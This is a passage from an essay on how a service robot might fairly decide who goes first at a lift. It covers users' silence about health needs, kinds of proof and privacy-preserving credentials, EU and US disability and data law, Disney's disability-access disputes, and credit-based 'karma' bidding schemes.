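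The argument implies that a building operator who promises to overlook silence makes the robot's decisions less accurate, provided that every user wants to go first and can show evidence without any burden. It doesn't settle what is fair. The dean's best policy underpays every professor who has no evidence, while the promise of 60 would have paid them correctly. An operator who cares more about users who have no evidence than about average accuracy could reasonably make the promise.

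The result also fails when some people don't want as much as they can get. In another example from Hart and colleagues, half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have bad evidence and are worth 30. The professors with bad evidence want a salary as close to 50 as possible, because a higher one would bring duties they dislike. Without a promise from the dean, they hide their evidence and the dean pays everyone 45, which is 15 more or less than each professor is worth.

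Now the dean promises 30 for bad evidence and 75 for none. A professor with bad evidence would rather be 20 below his ideal than 25 above it, so he shows what he has. The dean pays him the right salary and overpays only those who show nothing, by 15. The promise has to be binding, because once a professor shows nothing, the dean knows that 60 is the right salary and will want to pay that instead. If professors expected him to pay 60, those with bad evidence would go back to hiding it.

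Some of a robot's users are like the professor who doesn't want the extra duties. A woman who feels unsteady in a shopping centre may want a chair but not a medical team and onlookers. It would be strange to use the dean's method on her and make silence unattractive. But if the robot could promise to bring the chair and call nobody except in an emergency, she might tell it how she feels.

### People who hide what would help them

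In the theory so far, people keep quiet for selfish reasons. But a user who needs the lift may keep quiet even when speaking up would help her. She may be embarrassed about a weak bladder, or afraid that whoever reads her answer will think she is making a fuss. The formula still counts her in s, because the robot can't tell whether she has no proof or can't bring herself to mention the condition.

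Other people worry about what someone will do with the information. A job applicant may expect an employer to hold a disability against her. Peppet notes that American law forbids employers from asking applicants about disabilities. A passenger in a lift has less to lose, unless she expects the airport to pass the information on.

Distrust can also make silence mean different things in different groups. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 applicants to American colleges that had made admission test scores optional. Applicants with the highest scores sent them, as unravelling predicts, but some in the middle range did not. Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold reasonable scores. The researchers suggested that many in these groups considered the test biased and were unwilling to take part in it.

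A college that took silence to mean a low score would have underestimated these applicants. A robot could make the same mistake. If 40% of users in each of two equal-sized groups have bad knees, and a quarter of them stay silent about it in the first group but half do in the second, then 14% of silent users in the first group have bad knees, compared with 25% in the second. A single estimate for everyone would be 20%, too high for the first group and too low for the second. Separate estimates would be more accurate, but the robot would have to ask which group a user belongs to, and people who distrust it are unlikely to welcome the question.

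Other users don't know that a condition matters. A passenger with a heart problem may assume that the airport app is asking about wheelchairs, and someone who has always been anxious in crowds may not think of it as a condition. They would willingly answer if the app asked about these things.

### What people will tell a robot

There is little evidence about what people keep from robots. In a coin-toss experiment by Maréchal and colleagues, participants lied more on a form than to a person on a call, apparently because nobody was there to think badly of them. People might also find it easier to admit an embarrassing truth when nobody is there, but the experiment could not show this.

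Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, showed 200 people four short videos of a robot that helps a human coach. The robot had inferred from the client's fitness tracker and calendar that the client went cycling or jogging and that an evening marked "date night" might have included "an intimate activity". In two videos, the robot asked the client's permission before sharing these findings with the coach, and in the other two it shared them without asking.

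Viewers gave the robot higher ratings for trust and for proper handling of privacy when it asked the client's permission first. Telling the client in more detail what the robot had worked out made no significant difference. The client approved everything when asked, so viewers seem to have valued the mere chance to refuse.

The viewers judged a fictional client and disclosed nothing about themselves. People who trust a robot more may tell it more, but this experiment didn't measure that. Nilgar and colleagues also mention a study of kiosk robots in which a more transparent interface made users more satisfied but didn't significantly change their privacy behavior. An operator who explains data handling clearly may therefore please users without leading them to disclose more health problems, such as bad knees.

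### Does easy proof make privacy too expensive?

Peppet fears that unravelling will work too well. He begins with a driver whose insurer cuts his premium by up to 25% for letting it monitor his driving. Careful drivers accept such offers first. Once enough of them have accepted, a driver who refuses looks careless and pays more. In the end, even bad drivers may accept the monitor, because insurers will assume that anyone who refuses drives badly.

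Peppet thinks laws that give people control over their own information don't prevent this, because people can be pressed to share what they control. Rules against asking don't prevent it either. An employer who may not ask applicants whether they plan to have children will still hear from those who plan to have none, and can draw conclusions about the rest. Peppet mentions a firm that was installing iris scanners in León, Mexico. Its chief development officer expected everyone to join eventually, and said that "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

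Peppet takes little comfort in the limits on unravelling. He expects technology to make proof easier to provide, and he doubts that social norms will protect information that is worth money.

Insurers assume that a silent driver is a bad one, because drivers hide what would count against them. Alice, however, hides health information that would count in her favor. The robot takes her silence to mean that she is healthy, which may be the impression she wants to give. She keeps her privacy but has to wait for the lift, and nobody thinks worse of her.

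Peppet's fear applies more directly once a user has made a claim. Suppose Bob says he is late but won't scan his boarding card, because he doesn't want the airport's contractor to know where he is going. His refusal looks worse the easier it is to prove his claim, so if scanning takes two seconds and nearly everybody does it, the robot will conclude that he is lying.

The difference between Alice and a driver also weakens one of the legal remedies that Peppet considers, a rule that forbids using certain information. Such a rule helps sick people when it makes an insurer treat them like everyone else, but Alice would lose her priority if a robot could not use the fact that she is injured.

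Ignoring silence has a similar drawback, even though it seems respectful. It gives the worst service to people who are too ashamed to speak, some of whom may be in the greatest need. Drawing the statistically correct conclusion barely helps, since it spreads a credit of 0.7 over everyone who says nothing. The robot can't identify these users from their silence, however well it reasons.

A robot can sometimes make a user's silence matter less by choosing an option that works whether or not the user has an unstated need. Suppose it is guiding a silent user upstairs and can take either the steps or a slightly longer ramp. If there is a 14% chance that the user has a bad knee, the ramp is the better choice when the steps would harm someone with a bad knee more than about seven times as much as the detour would inconvenience anyone. The user gets a suitable route without telling the robot anything,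 and other users don't have to spend a turn answering a question.

### Asking so that fewer people stay silent

When only one person can go first, the robot has to rely on people speaking up. An app can make this easier by asking about needs instead of diagnoses. A user might answer no to "Can you stand for five minutes?" because of arthritis, pregnancy, heart disease or a bad night's sleep, and the answer doesn't reveal which. The question also helps identify needs among people who don't think of themselves as ill or disabled.

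The disadvantage is that a need is easier to exaggerate than a diagnosis. Almost anyone can decide that five minutes is too long. Suppose that, in the group of 100 where 40 people have bad knees, the new question reduces the number who hide theirs from ten to four, but leads three of the 60 healthy users to claim that they can't stand. The robot now misses six fewer people but believes three false claims. That is probably worthwhile for a lift, though it might not be if six healthy users exaggerated for every person who stopped hiding a bad knee.

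Users should also know how their silence will affect the service they get. Reichert and colleagues already warn people who opt out that their service may change, but a vague warning could frighten someone into revealing more than she needs to. It would be better to tell users that other people may take the lift first, which usually means a wait of about a minute. Alice can then decide whether her privacy is worth the wait. Economists writing on VoxEU similarly advise policymakers to help customers understand what a seller's silence about a product means.

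The app could offer "I'd rather not say" beside "yes" and "no". If that answer earned more points than "no", healthy users would soon choose it, so the robot should treat the two alike when it decides who goes first. The operator could still use the separate answer to see how many people are reluctant to answer each question. A question that many people decline probably needs rewording.

RobEthiChor already discloses conditions one at a time to protect privacy, but it starts with the one its user grades highest, which may also be the most embarrassing. Users could choose the order themselves, and Alice might choose to have her anxiety disclosed last, only if needed. This could change the result only if each user's values favoured the other user. Otherwise, the robots would eventually reach her anxiety and give it the same weight.

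In about a quarter of the test runs, however, negotiations failed only after both robots had revealed every condition on their users' lists, and the robots used the default rule anyway. Alice should therefore also be able to tell her robot to stop before it mentions her anxiety and use the default rule instead.

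## What proof may be asked for, and what asking costs honest users

A user who tells the robot about a condition may have to give evidence of it. Of the conditions Reichert and colleagues mention, some emergencies and accessibility needs are much easier to show than distress or fatigue.

| Kind of proof | Examples | Who may get through wrongly | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Boarding pass, clinic appointment | Someone with a real booking and plenty of time | Someone rushing to a sick relative |
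| Issued credential | Proof of age, disability card | Someone who borrows a card, or a holder who can wait as easily as anyone | People with a new injury or no diagnosis |
| Sensing | Wheelchair, limp | Anyone willing to sit in a wheelchair or limp | People whose disability doesn't show |
| No ready proof | Pain, anxiety, fatigue | Anyone, if the robot takes their word | Everyone, if it insists on proof |

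Records are good evidence because an airline or clinic made them for its own purposes. But Bob's boarding pass proves only when his flight leaves, not whether a delayed train or an hour of shopping made him late. Frequent flyers might also leave home later if they knew a robot would rush them through.

A credential depends on an earlier decision by an official or a doctor. That works well for age, but an office that issues disability cards may have set its criteria for parking or benefits. A deaf man can hold a valid card even though he can stand in line as long as anyone. Alice, the athlete with the injured leg, will probably have recovered before an office answers her application.

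A robot that senses its users' needs doesn't have to question them, but one that gives way to wheelchairs may fail to give way to a woman with heart failure who is standing beside a wheelchair. It can also mistake honest people for liars, such as a wheelchair user who stands up to reach the lift button.

A doctor's letter is limited proof of pain, because much of it will repeat what the patient told the doctor. It does add the doctor's judgement, and a liar would have to deceive the doctor as well as the robot. But an honest patient would have to go to an appointment to get one.

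### Proving one fact and nothing else

A plastic card usually shows its holder's name and photograph, which the robot doesn't need. A digital credential can avoid this through selective disclosure, which lets the holder reveal one fact and keep the rest hidden. In a common design, Alice would prove that she is entitled to assistance like this:

1. A public office assesses Alice and lists some facts about her, such as her name, her date of birth and "entitled to assistance: yes".
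2. For each fact, the office picks a long random number, called a salt, and computes a fingerprint, H(salt, fact). The function H is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
3. The office digitally signs the list of fingerprints, together with an expiry date and a public key that belongs to Alice's phone. It sends her phone the signed list, the facts and the salts.
4. At the lift, the robot asks for the entitlement and sends the phone a fresh random number. Alice sees the request and approves it.
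5. The phone sends the signed list, the one fact and its salt. It also signs the robot's number with a private key that never leaves the phone.
6. The robot recomputes the fingerprint and finds it on the list. It then checks both signatures and makes sure that the credential hasn't expired and that the office hasn't withdrawn it.

Without the salts, the robot could guess the hidden facts. A living person has only about 40,000 possible dates of birth, so a computer could fingerprint them all and see which one matched. The robot's fresh number stops a thief from recording Alice's answer and replaying it later.

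Two robots could still work out that they had met the same person by comparing their data, because the phone sends the same signed list every time. The office can prevent this by issuing Alice a stack of single-use credentials. Another solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

A method that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows how such a proof is possible. Suppose a phone has to prove that it holds a secret number x without revealing it. Everyone knows y, the remainder when 2 to the power x is divided by 23. If x is 3, then y is 8.

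- The phone picks a random r, say 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9.
- The robot replies with a random challenge c, say 4.
- The phone sends s = r + c × x = 17, which it may reduce to 6 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
- The robot checks that 2⁶ and 9 × 8⁴ leave the same remainder. Both leave 18.

A phone without x could prepare a correct answer to one challenge, but it would have to guess which challenge the robot would send, and real systems use numbers so large that guessing is hopeless. The random r hides x from the robot. With a more complex proof, Alice's phone can show that it holds a valid list from the office containing "entitled to assistance: yes", without sending the list or the signature.

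The mathematics can't correct a mistake by the office, and it can't stop Alice from lending her unlocked phone to her brother. A face check at the lift would stop him but would also identify her. People in the corridor can still see who the robot lets through.

### Wallets and cards in late 2026

Europe is building the means to do this on a large scale. Under Regulation 2024/1183, every EU country must offer its residents a Digital Identity Wallet, an app for storing and showing credentials, by late December 2026. In November, weeks before that deadline, Germany's launch was planned for the beginning of January 2027. The wallets must support selective disclosure. The regulation's preamble also calls on countries to include privacy technologies such as zero-knowledge proofs, but this is not binding.

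Under other provisions, if a robot's operator wants data from wallets, it must register, declare what it will ask for and ask for nothing more. Nobody may put people at a disadvantage for not using a wallet, so the robot would need to give them another way to make a claim.

The European Disability Card is further off, since Directive 2024/2841 gives countries until June 2027 to pass the necessary laws and until June 2028 to apply them. Visitors from other EU countries can then use the card to get the same special treatment as disabled residents, including priority where a venue offers it. Each country will still decide who counts as disabled, so the same bad back may qualify someone for a card in one country but not in another.

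### What an operator may ask

American law often protects people from having to show papers. Three rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the country's main disability law, come close to the robot's problem:

- When the purpose of a dog isn't obvious, a shop may ask whether its owner needs it because of a disability and what task it has learned to do. Staff may not ask for documents or about the disability itself.
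- A theatre may not demand a doctor's note before it sells a wheelchair space. It may ask whether the seat is for someone who needs it, ask for a written statement from season-ticket buyers, and investigate if it has good cause to suspect fraud.
- When someone arrives on a motorised device that isn't a wheelchair, such as a Segway, a venue may ask for credible assurance that a disability makes it necessary. A disability parking permit is enough. So is the person's word, unless something that staff can see contradicts it.

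A robot could adopt the last rule almost unchanged. It would believe a user who says she can't stand for long, unless its sensors showed otherwise. It would have to be careful about what counts as a contradiction, because a wheelchair user who stands up may still need the chair.

Regulators have sometimes allowed more paperwork after complaints that people were cheating. Since 2021, US airlines, which come under a different law, have been able to require a form about a service dog's training and health. The change followed years of complaints about passengers passing off pets as support animals.

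But fear of misuse doesn't justify every restriction. In March 2026, the US Justice Department sued the owner of the SeaWorld parks for banning wheeled walkers with seats. The company said it banned them in response to repeated safety incidents involving misuse, and that it offered free alternatives (Schneider, *DOJ sues SeaWorld’s parent company over ban on wheeled walkers*, 2026). In its complaint, quoted in The Progressive's *‘You Can’t Bring that With You’* (2026), the government accepts that parks may set safety rules but argues that the rules must be based on "actual risks" and not on stereotypes.

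In Europe, the main limit on what proof a robot may ask for is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Health data is a broad category. In 2003, under an earlier law, the EU's Court of Justice held that it included a remark on a website that a colleague had injured her foot. In 2022, the court held that data can count as sensitive if it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, so even a record of "entitled to assistance: yes" probably qualifies.

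Consent must also be freely given. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* discuss an airline that asks a passenger for health information so that it can help her board. The Board accepts her explicit consent because the airline needs the information to give the help she requested, and she could still fly without that help. The operator of an airport robot could rely on similar reasoning, but only for information the robot needs, so it shouldn't collect a diagnosis if a yes or no would do.

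The EU's AI Act limits what a robot may infer from people's faces, voices and other bodily data. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use such data to infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It has also banned systems that use the data to deduce certain traits, including religious or philosophical beliefs, so a robot may not try to infer that part of a user's ethical profile from their face.

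Neither ban covers a robot that judges whether a shopper looks anxious or disabled. The Act treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use, along with using bodily data to sort people by sensitive traits. An amendment postponed the detailed duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A duty to tell people that such a system is observing them has applied since August 2026. The Act's preamble does not count pain or fatigue as emotions, so a robot that guesses whether someone is anxious faces stricter rules than one that guesses whether they are tired.

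### Disney stops taking guests' word

For decades, Disney's American theme parks have had to decide whether to believe guests who say that a disability makes waiting in line difficult. Lines for popular rides can last two hours. Until 2013, these guests could get a Guest Assistance Card without medical proof. Disability Scoop's *Judge Finds ‘No Basis’ For ADA Claims Against Disney* (2017) reports that the card let them go to the front of long lines.

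*‘This isn’t what Walt and Roy would have wanted’* (Schneider, 2025) describes disabled "tour guides" who charged able-bodied visitors, sometimes hundreds of dollars, to take them to the front of the line. The guides could have passed any test of disability, so stricter proof would not have stopped them.

In 2013, Disney replaced the card with the Disability Access Service (DAS). Guests booked a return time based on the current wait and waited outside the line. This made a false claim less valuable without requiring proof. Families of autistic children sued because even a wait outside the line could lead to meltdowns. A Florida judge ruled for Disney in 2016. An appeals court revived the case in 2018, but Disney won at trial in 2020 and again on appeal in 2022.

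Disney said in court papers that the share of guests with DAS passes had risen from about 5% to 20% in a dozen years. We can't tell from that figure how many of them were lying. In 2021, Disney replaced its free line-skipping system with a paid one, Genie+. Entrepreneur reports that some guests then abused DAS to avoid paying, but disabled guests who had managed with the free system also had a new reason to apply.

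Disney changed the rules for its Disability Access Service (DAS) in Florida in May 2024 and in California a month later. It limited the service to guests who could not wait in a normal line because of "a developmental disability like autism or similar". Applicants had to speak by video to a Disney employee, who could bring in a health professional from an outside company. Anyone who made a false statement to get DAS faced a permanent ban from the parks and, AARP notes, the loss of passes they had already bought.

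A penalty as heavy as a lifetime ban could let an operator check only a few claims, but Disney interviewed everyone. The ban also doesn't explain why so many disabled guests lost the service. Shannon Bonadurer, who can't wait long in the heat because she has an ileostomy bag, told Schneider that Disney had refused the service to her and her son, who is blind and has cerebral palsy and autism. She objected to the company deciding "whether you're disabled enough".

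McCune Law Group's *Class Action Complaint for Damages* (2025) alleges that Disney rejected the plaintiff, Trisha Malone, who has a physical disability, although she was willing to present evidence that she could not safely wait in long lines. If so, better proof would not have helped her, because Disney had removed her kind of need from its list of qualifying needs. The complaint also alleges that applicants had to discuss their symptoms where other guests could hear, and that they first had to agree not to join a class action. It relies on an ADA rule against eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary.

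Disney replies that the ADA doesn't require it to treat people with different disabilities alike. Its lawyers compared DAS to a crowded cinema, where a wheelchair user might get priority seating while a deaf person might get only a seat with captions. Disney offers other arrangements, such as letting a visitor leave a line and rejoin their party before the ride. But a Florida visitor who uses a power wheelchair says the chair can't get back out of some lines. Mike (2026), in *Disney DAS Discrimination Complaint Advances to State Investigation After Mediation Deadline Missed*, reports that the complaint went to a state investigation after a mediation deadline passed in March 2026.

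That month, 5% of shareholder votes supported an independent review of Disney's disability policies. Wheelchair Travel's *News Roundup*, published after the vote, described a class action against the changes as still pending. Disney has since made adjustments but kept the Disability Access Service (DAS). In October 2026, Diservations' *Denied DAS?* reported that some guests without DAS were using return times issued at individual rides to wait outside with their families. In November, Disney extended DAS to more meetings with costumed characters, according to TouringPlans' *Disney Expands Disability Access Service (DAS) Offerings*.

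### Why being asked can hurt

Having to prove a need can hurt people even when they succeed. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff explains why in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998). He considers a state that wants to support people who can't find work but not people who choose not to look for it. When jobs are plentiful, an unemployed man has to convince an official that he tried to find work and nobody wanted him, which he may never have admitted even to himself. Wolff calls having to disclose this "shameful revelation."

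Wolff adds that such questioning subjects people to a mistrust that better-off people rarely face. He thinks people who care about equality should value both fairness and respect, and that a slightly less fair system may sometimes be better because it doesn't humiliate those it is supposed to help.

Demanding proof might discourage honest users more than liars. In a lift, only a minute may be at stake, so an honest user with a weak bladder might give up her claim rather than explain it in a corridor. A liar may find the same conversation easier because he doesn't have the problem.

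In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes a different injury, testimonial injustice, which a speaker suffers when prejudice leads a listener to believe them less than they deserve. In Fricker's view, this wrongs people as knowers, because it treats them as unable to contribute what they know. Pain assessment is a well-documented example. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (2016), Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues found that about half of the white American medical students and trainee doctors they studied held at least one false belief about biological differences between Black and white people, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who held more of these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's.

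Fricker asks listeners to notice prejudice and correct for it, which doesn't require believing everyone. She also doesn't count an honest mistake about whom to believe as testimonial injustice. A robot that asks a randomly chosen tenth of its users for proof doesn't wrong them in this way. A robot that takes the word of wheelchair users but questions everyone else might, if its designers assumed that people who look healthy usually are healthy.

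A recent American lawsuit shows how hard it can be to satisfy people who ask for proof. Andrea Hall, a lawyer with long COVID, became too ill to continue a trial. She alleged that the judge doubted her, and he asked for proof after she came to court in a wheelchair. Colorado Politics' *Federal judge dismisses lawyer’s disability discrimination claims against judge* (2026) reports that she sued under the ADA and lost, partly because her complaint gave no information about her symptoms, so she would have had to disclose more to be protected from disbelief.

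Another reason to take users at their word is that they know some things better than anyone else can. The International Association for the Study of Pain writes in the notes to its 2020 definition that "a person's report of an experience as pain should be respected". If a person sincerely says she is in pain, no scan can show that she is wrong. Likewise, Bob knows what he cares about better than a robot that has watched him for five minutes.

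This is a good argument against correcting people, but it assumes that they are sincere. Alice's authority about her own pain makes her unlikely to be mistaken about it. She could still be lying, since a liar also knows whether he is in pain. Her authority also doesn't extend to comparisons. She knows that her leg hurts, but not whether it hurts more than Bob's back.

### What honest users lose when nobody asks

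Honest people can also lose when a robot believes everyone. Suppose a lift can carry 30 priority passengers an hour. If 20 people who need it arrive each hour, they all get in. If another 40 falsely claim the same need and the robot can't tell them apart, 60 people compete for 30 places, and on average only ten of the 20 in need get one.

Both sides of the argument are therefore concerned about the same 20 people. Let b be what each of them loses by missing a place, and k what each loses through the shame and trouble of giving proof. If the robot asks for no proof, they lose 10b in total. If it asks for proof that all of them have and no liar can fake, they lose 20k. Asking for proof is better for them when k is less than half of b.

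If five of the 20 have no proof, the group loses 5b + 15k, so asking for proof is better than letting the liars in only if k is less than a third of b. If ten have none, the group loses 10b + 10k, which is worse than letting the liars in, however small k is. Many disabled guests say that Disney's new rules affected them in a similar way. The liars lose their places too, and people in the ordinary line benefit, but that does little for the people the service was meant to help.

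Some kinds of proof largely avoid the dispute. A boarding pass reveals nothing shameful, and an airport can ask every late passenger to scan one. Proof of being over 70 reveals little that an onlooker couldn't guess. Neither requires the robot to judge whether a person seems sincere.

A yes-or-no credential, which shows only that its holder qualifies for assistance, would spare honest users much of the burden of proof. The holder may have had to sit through the kind of shameful interview that Wolff describes, but she does so once, at a public office, instead of at every lift, and the robot never learns her diagnosis. The robot should also accept other ways of making a claim, since people with recent injuries won't have the credential. Even then, once most people carry one, a user who refuses to show it may look like a liar, which is the pressure Peppet feared.

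Nothing comparable exists for pain, anxiety or fatigue. An interviewer can ask more questions, as Disney's does, but the answers are the same kind of evidence, and the honest user has to reveal more each time.

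## Credits, waiting and effort as the price of a claim

Users who can't prove that they are tired or in pain can still show how much a turn matters to them by giving up credits, time or effort for it. Without that requirement, everyone does best to make the strongest claim. Having to give something up gives people who would gain little from going first a reason to let others go ahead.

If users had to pay money to make a claim, a rich shopper in no hurry could outbid a poor one who can hardly stand. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, make a similar objection to ride-hailing companies that raise fares when demand is high. They propose using credits called karma instead, which people earn by giving way to others and cannot buy.

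### How karma credits work

Every user starts with the same number of credits. When two users want the same lift, the system works like this:

1. Each user's robot secretly bids a whole number of credits, up to the user's balance.
2. The user with the higher bid goes first. A coin toss settles ties.
3. The winner pays the bid, either directly to the other user or into a pool that the system shares out among everyone.

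Suppose three neighbours start with nine credits each, and winners pay the other user directly. The bids below come from an example about three cars at road junctions in a later paper, *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024).

| Meeting | Bids | Alice's balance | Bob's balance | Carol's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Alice, late for a flight, meets Bob | Alice 6, Bob 2 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
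| Bob, late for the doctor, meets Carol | Bob 6, Carol 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Carol, late for an exam, meets Alice | Carol 6, Alice 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose going first is worth 10 on an urgent day and 1 on an ordinary day. Each neighbour has won a turn worth 10 and given up one worth 1, whereas coin tosses would have given each of them 5.5 on average. All three have their nine credits back, and nobody had to tell the robot about a flight, a doctor or an exam.

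Alice would be worse off if she also bid high on ordinary days. Suppose she has six credits, nothing urgent today and a flight tomorrow, and whoever she meets will bid five. If she bids six today, she wins a turn worth 1 and has no credits left for tomorrow. If she bids one, she loses today's turn but receives five credits, and can easily win tomorrow's turn, which is worth 10.

In general, she does best to choose the bid b that gives the highest value of

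u × p(b) + α × W(b)

Here u is what going first is worth to her today, and p(b) is the chance that her bid wins. W(b) is what she can expect from later meetings with her remaining credits, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about those meetings. A higher bid improves her chance today but leaves her worse off later, so it is worthwhile only if u is large enough.

A bid still isn't an exact measure of urgency, because it also depends on the bidder's balance. Someone with three credits left can't outbid a neighbour who offers four for a less urgent need. Elokda and colleagues therefore don't claim that people will bid what a turn is worth to them. They prove that a large population has at least one stable pattern of bidding, in which nobody can gain by being the only one to bid differently. For the game in their later experiment, they calculate that such a pattern would achieve more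 than 99% of the possible benefit.

American food banks already use a similar system to bid for donated food with "shares", which the system redistributes at the end of each day. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) extends the rule to many users and resources, so a hospital with three free robots could give them to the three highest bidders. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026) uses credits to reassign air traffic slots, but its participants already hold slots and exchange them.

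### When 400 people tried it

Elokda and colleagues tested karma on 400 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They played in 20 groups of 20, for 50 rounds. Each person started with nine credits and could hold at most 18. In each round, the software paired people at random, told each person how urgent the round was for them, and gave them ten seconds to bid. Winners gave up the credits they had bid and added the urgency to their score, and the software divided those credits equally among the group. A higher score earned a larger cash bonus.

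In half the groups, urgency was 5 in about half of the rounds and 1 in the rest. In the other groups, it was 9 in about a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest. The average was 3 either way. Half of the groups with each pattern could bid any number of their credits, while the others could bid only zero or half their balance.

The benchmark was a coin toss for every pair. With the frequent, moderate urgency, total scores would rise by a third if the more urgent person always won. With the rare, severe urgency, they would rise by a half. The groups achieved much less:

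| Urgency | Possible gain over coin tosses | Median gain of the ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in half of rounds | 33% | 5.2% |
| 9 in a quarter of rounds | 50% | 9.1% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than coin tosses, but typically by less than a fifth of what was possible. The difference in results between the two urgency patterns could be due to chance. Choosing between two bids worked about as well as choosing from the full range, so an app for people in a hurry could offer just two.

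Much of the loss came from spending credits on rounds that weren't urgent. The median bid was three credits in those rounds and four in urgent ones. People who stayed within about one credit of the best bid got almost the whole benefit. In one version, graduate students from a game theory class had a median gain of 37%, compared with 13% for online participants. So people can learn to bid well, but we can't assume that visitors to a shopping centre have studied game theory.

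To see who lost out, the researchers ranked participants by how well they did and compared each tenth with the same tenth under coin tosses. Nine of the ten did better with karma, though the second-lowest tenth's advantage was small and not always statistically clear. The bottom tenth did worse, with a median score 52% below the coin-toss average, compared with 32% below for the unluckiest tenth under coin tosses.

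Elokda and colleagues attribute this mainly to people who stopped playing, because the software then bid zero for them. But only 23 people dropped out, and the bottom tenth contained 40 people, so at least 17 of those 40 were still playing. Without the dropouts, even the bottom tenth did better than under coin tosses in most versions.

Like those dropouts, a resident who never opens the app would collect credits until he reached the limit and lose every turn to people who bid. It would be fairer for his robot to bid a moderate amount unless he chose otherwise.

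### Letting software do the bidding

Bidding credits is harder than bidding money because credits buy nothing else, so a new user can't know whether four credits is a lot. In *To Spend or to Gain*, Berriaud, Elokda and colleagues (2025) propose software that learns what credits are worth while it bids. In their example, commuters compete for space on a fast road, the winners pay the highest losing bid, and everyone gets an equal share of the payments.

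The software keeps an estimate of what one credit is worth and bids

what going first is worth today / what a credit is worth

If a turn is worth 10 to Alice and her software values a credit at 2, it bids five credits. On a day when the turn is worth 2, it bids one. When she spends more credits than she receives, the software raises its estimate of a credit's value. If the estimate rises to 2.5, the next bid for a turn worth 10 falls to four. When she receives more than she spends, the software lowers the estimate and bids more.

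Berriaud and colleagues prove that this does as well as possible for one user in the long run if the pattern of other people's bids stays the same. If everybody uses the software, the bidding settles down. If there are also many users and any two of them rarely meet, nobody can gain much by switching to another strategy. That last result wouldn't cover a small block of flats. Neighbours who meet every morning might learn to push up each other's prices, because even the losers receive a share of what the winner pays.

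The software still has to ask Alice how much today's turn matters, but now she has a reason to answer truthfully. If she calls every day urgent, the software will spend her credits on ordinary days.

### Rationing the word "urgent"

A simpler system would replace bids with a fixed number of urgent claims per user. If users have urgent needs on about a quarter of days, each must call exactly five of the next 20 meetings urgent. A user who claims urgency on an ordinary day will then have one fewer claim for urgent days.

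*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows how widely this idea applies. In its first example, two people vote on a question that each cares about either a little or a lot. If the person who cares more wins a tie, both will always claim to care a lot. But if they vote on two questions, the rule can require each person to say which one matters more to them. A person who lied would then give up the question they care more about to win the other.

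Their general rule requires each person's reports to match the frequencies the designer expects, and then treats the reports as true. As the number of decisions grows, the share of false reports falls towards zero and the outcome approaches what the designer would have chosen with full information. A person who is as truthful as the limits allow is guaranteed nearly the intended benefit, whatever the others do. Groups who lie together can't gain much. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later corrected one of the paper's definitions, but the main result still holds.

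The limits force some false reports. With 20 meetings and a one in four chance of urgency, a user will have seven urgent days in some periods and three in others, so on average about 1.5 of the 20 reports, or 8%, have to be false. With 200 meetings, about five reports have to be false, or 2.4%.

In the model, people know how much every decision matters before they report on any of them, but a robot's users would have to decide day by day whether to save a claim for later. The theorem also requires the decisions to be independent, so it applies better to delayed trains than to an illness that makes every day of one week urgent.

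The operator must also know how often people's needs are urgent, which karma doesn't require. Elokda and colleagues simulated a badly informed operator who allowed either about half or about twice the right number of urgent claims. The system still achieved about half of the possible gain, more than their participants achieved with karma. But the simulated users reported as honestly as the limits allowed, and real users might not.

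### What credits can't compare

Credits show whether a person's need is more urgent today than on other days, but not whether Alice needs the lift more than Bob does.

Suppose going first is worth 1 to Bob on ordinary days and 9 on urgent ones. Alice has a permanent disability, so going first is worth ten times as much to her, 10 on ordinary days and 90 on urgent ones. If they have urgent days equally often, they will bid in exactly the same way, because multiplying the value of all Alice's turns by ten multiplies both parts of the formula for her best bid and leaves that bid unchanged. When Bob has an urgent day and Alice an ordinary one, he outbids her, even though going first is worth 9 to him and 10 to her.

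A person whose need is always the same is worse off, since she has no ordinary days on which to save credits. Someone with a new injury has a similar problem while the injury lasts. Her saved credits might cover a few days, but not six weeks on crutches.

The operator could give disabled residents more credits. But anyone who falsely claimed a disability would then benefit at every later meeting, so the operator would again have to ask for proof, though only when someone opened an account and not at every lift.

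Alice could offer ten times as much money as Bob, but what people will pay depends on how much they have as well as on how much they need. Macías, who devised a karma system for voting, argues that any other use of karma needs a clear reason for not letting people trade credits for money, because trading would normally put the resource to better use. But if Alice is poor, she might sell her credits to pay for food and then have to wait on a bad leg. A ban on trading prevents that, but it also stops a healthy neighbour from selling credits when he would rather have the money.

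Credits also work only if users expect to meet the robot again. A traveller who doesn't has no reason to save, so α is zero and he bids everything. If all travellers receive nine credits on arrival, they will all bid nine, and a coin toss will decide every conflict between them. Airport staff, who use the lifts every day, could save more than nine and outbid any traveller.

An account shared across many airports would give frequent flyers a reason to save credits. But each new account would come with free credits, so the operator would have to stop people from opening several. It would also have to keep every balance between journeys.

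### Paying with time or effort

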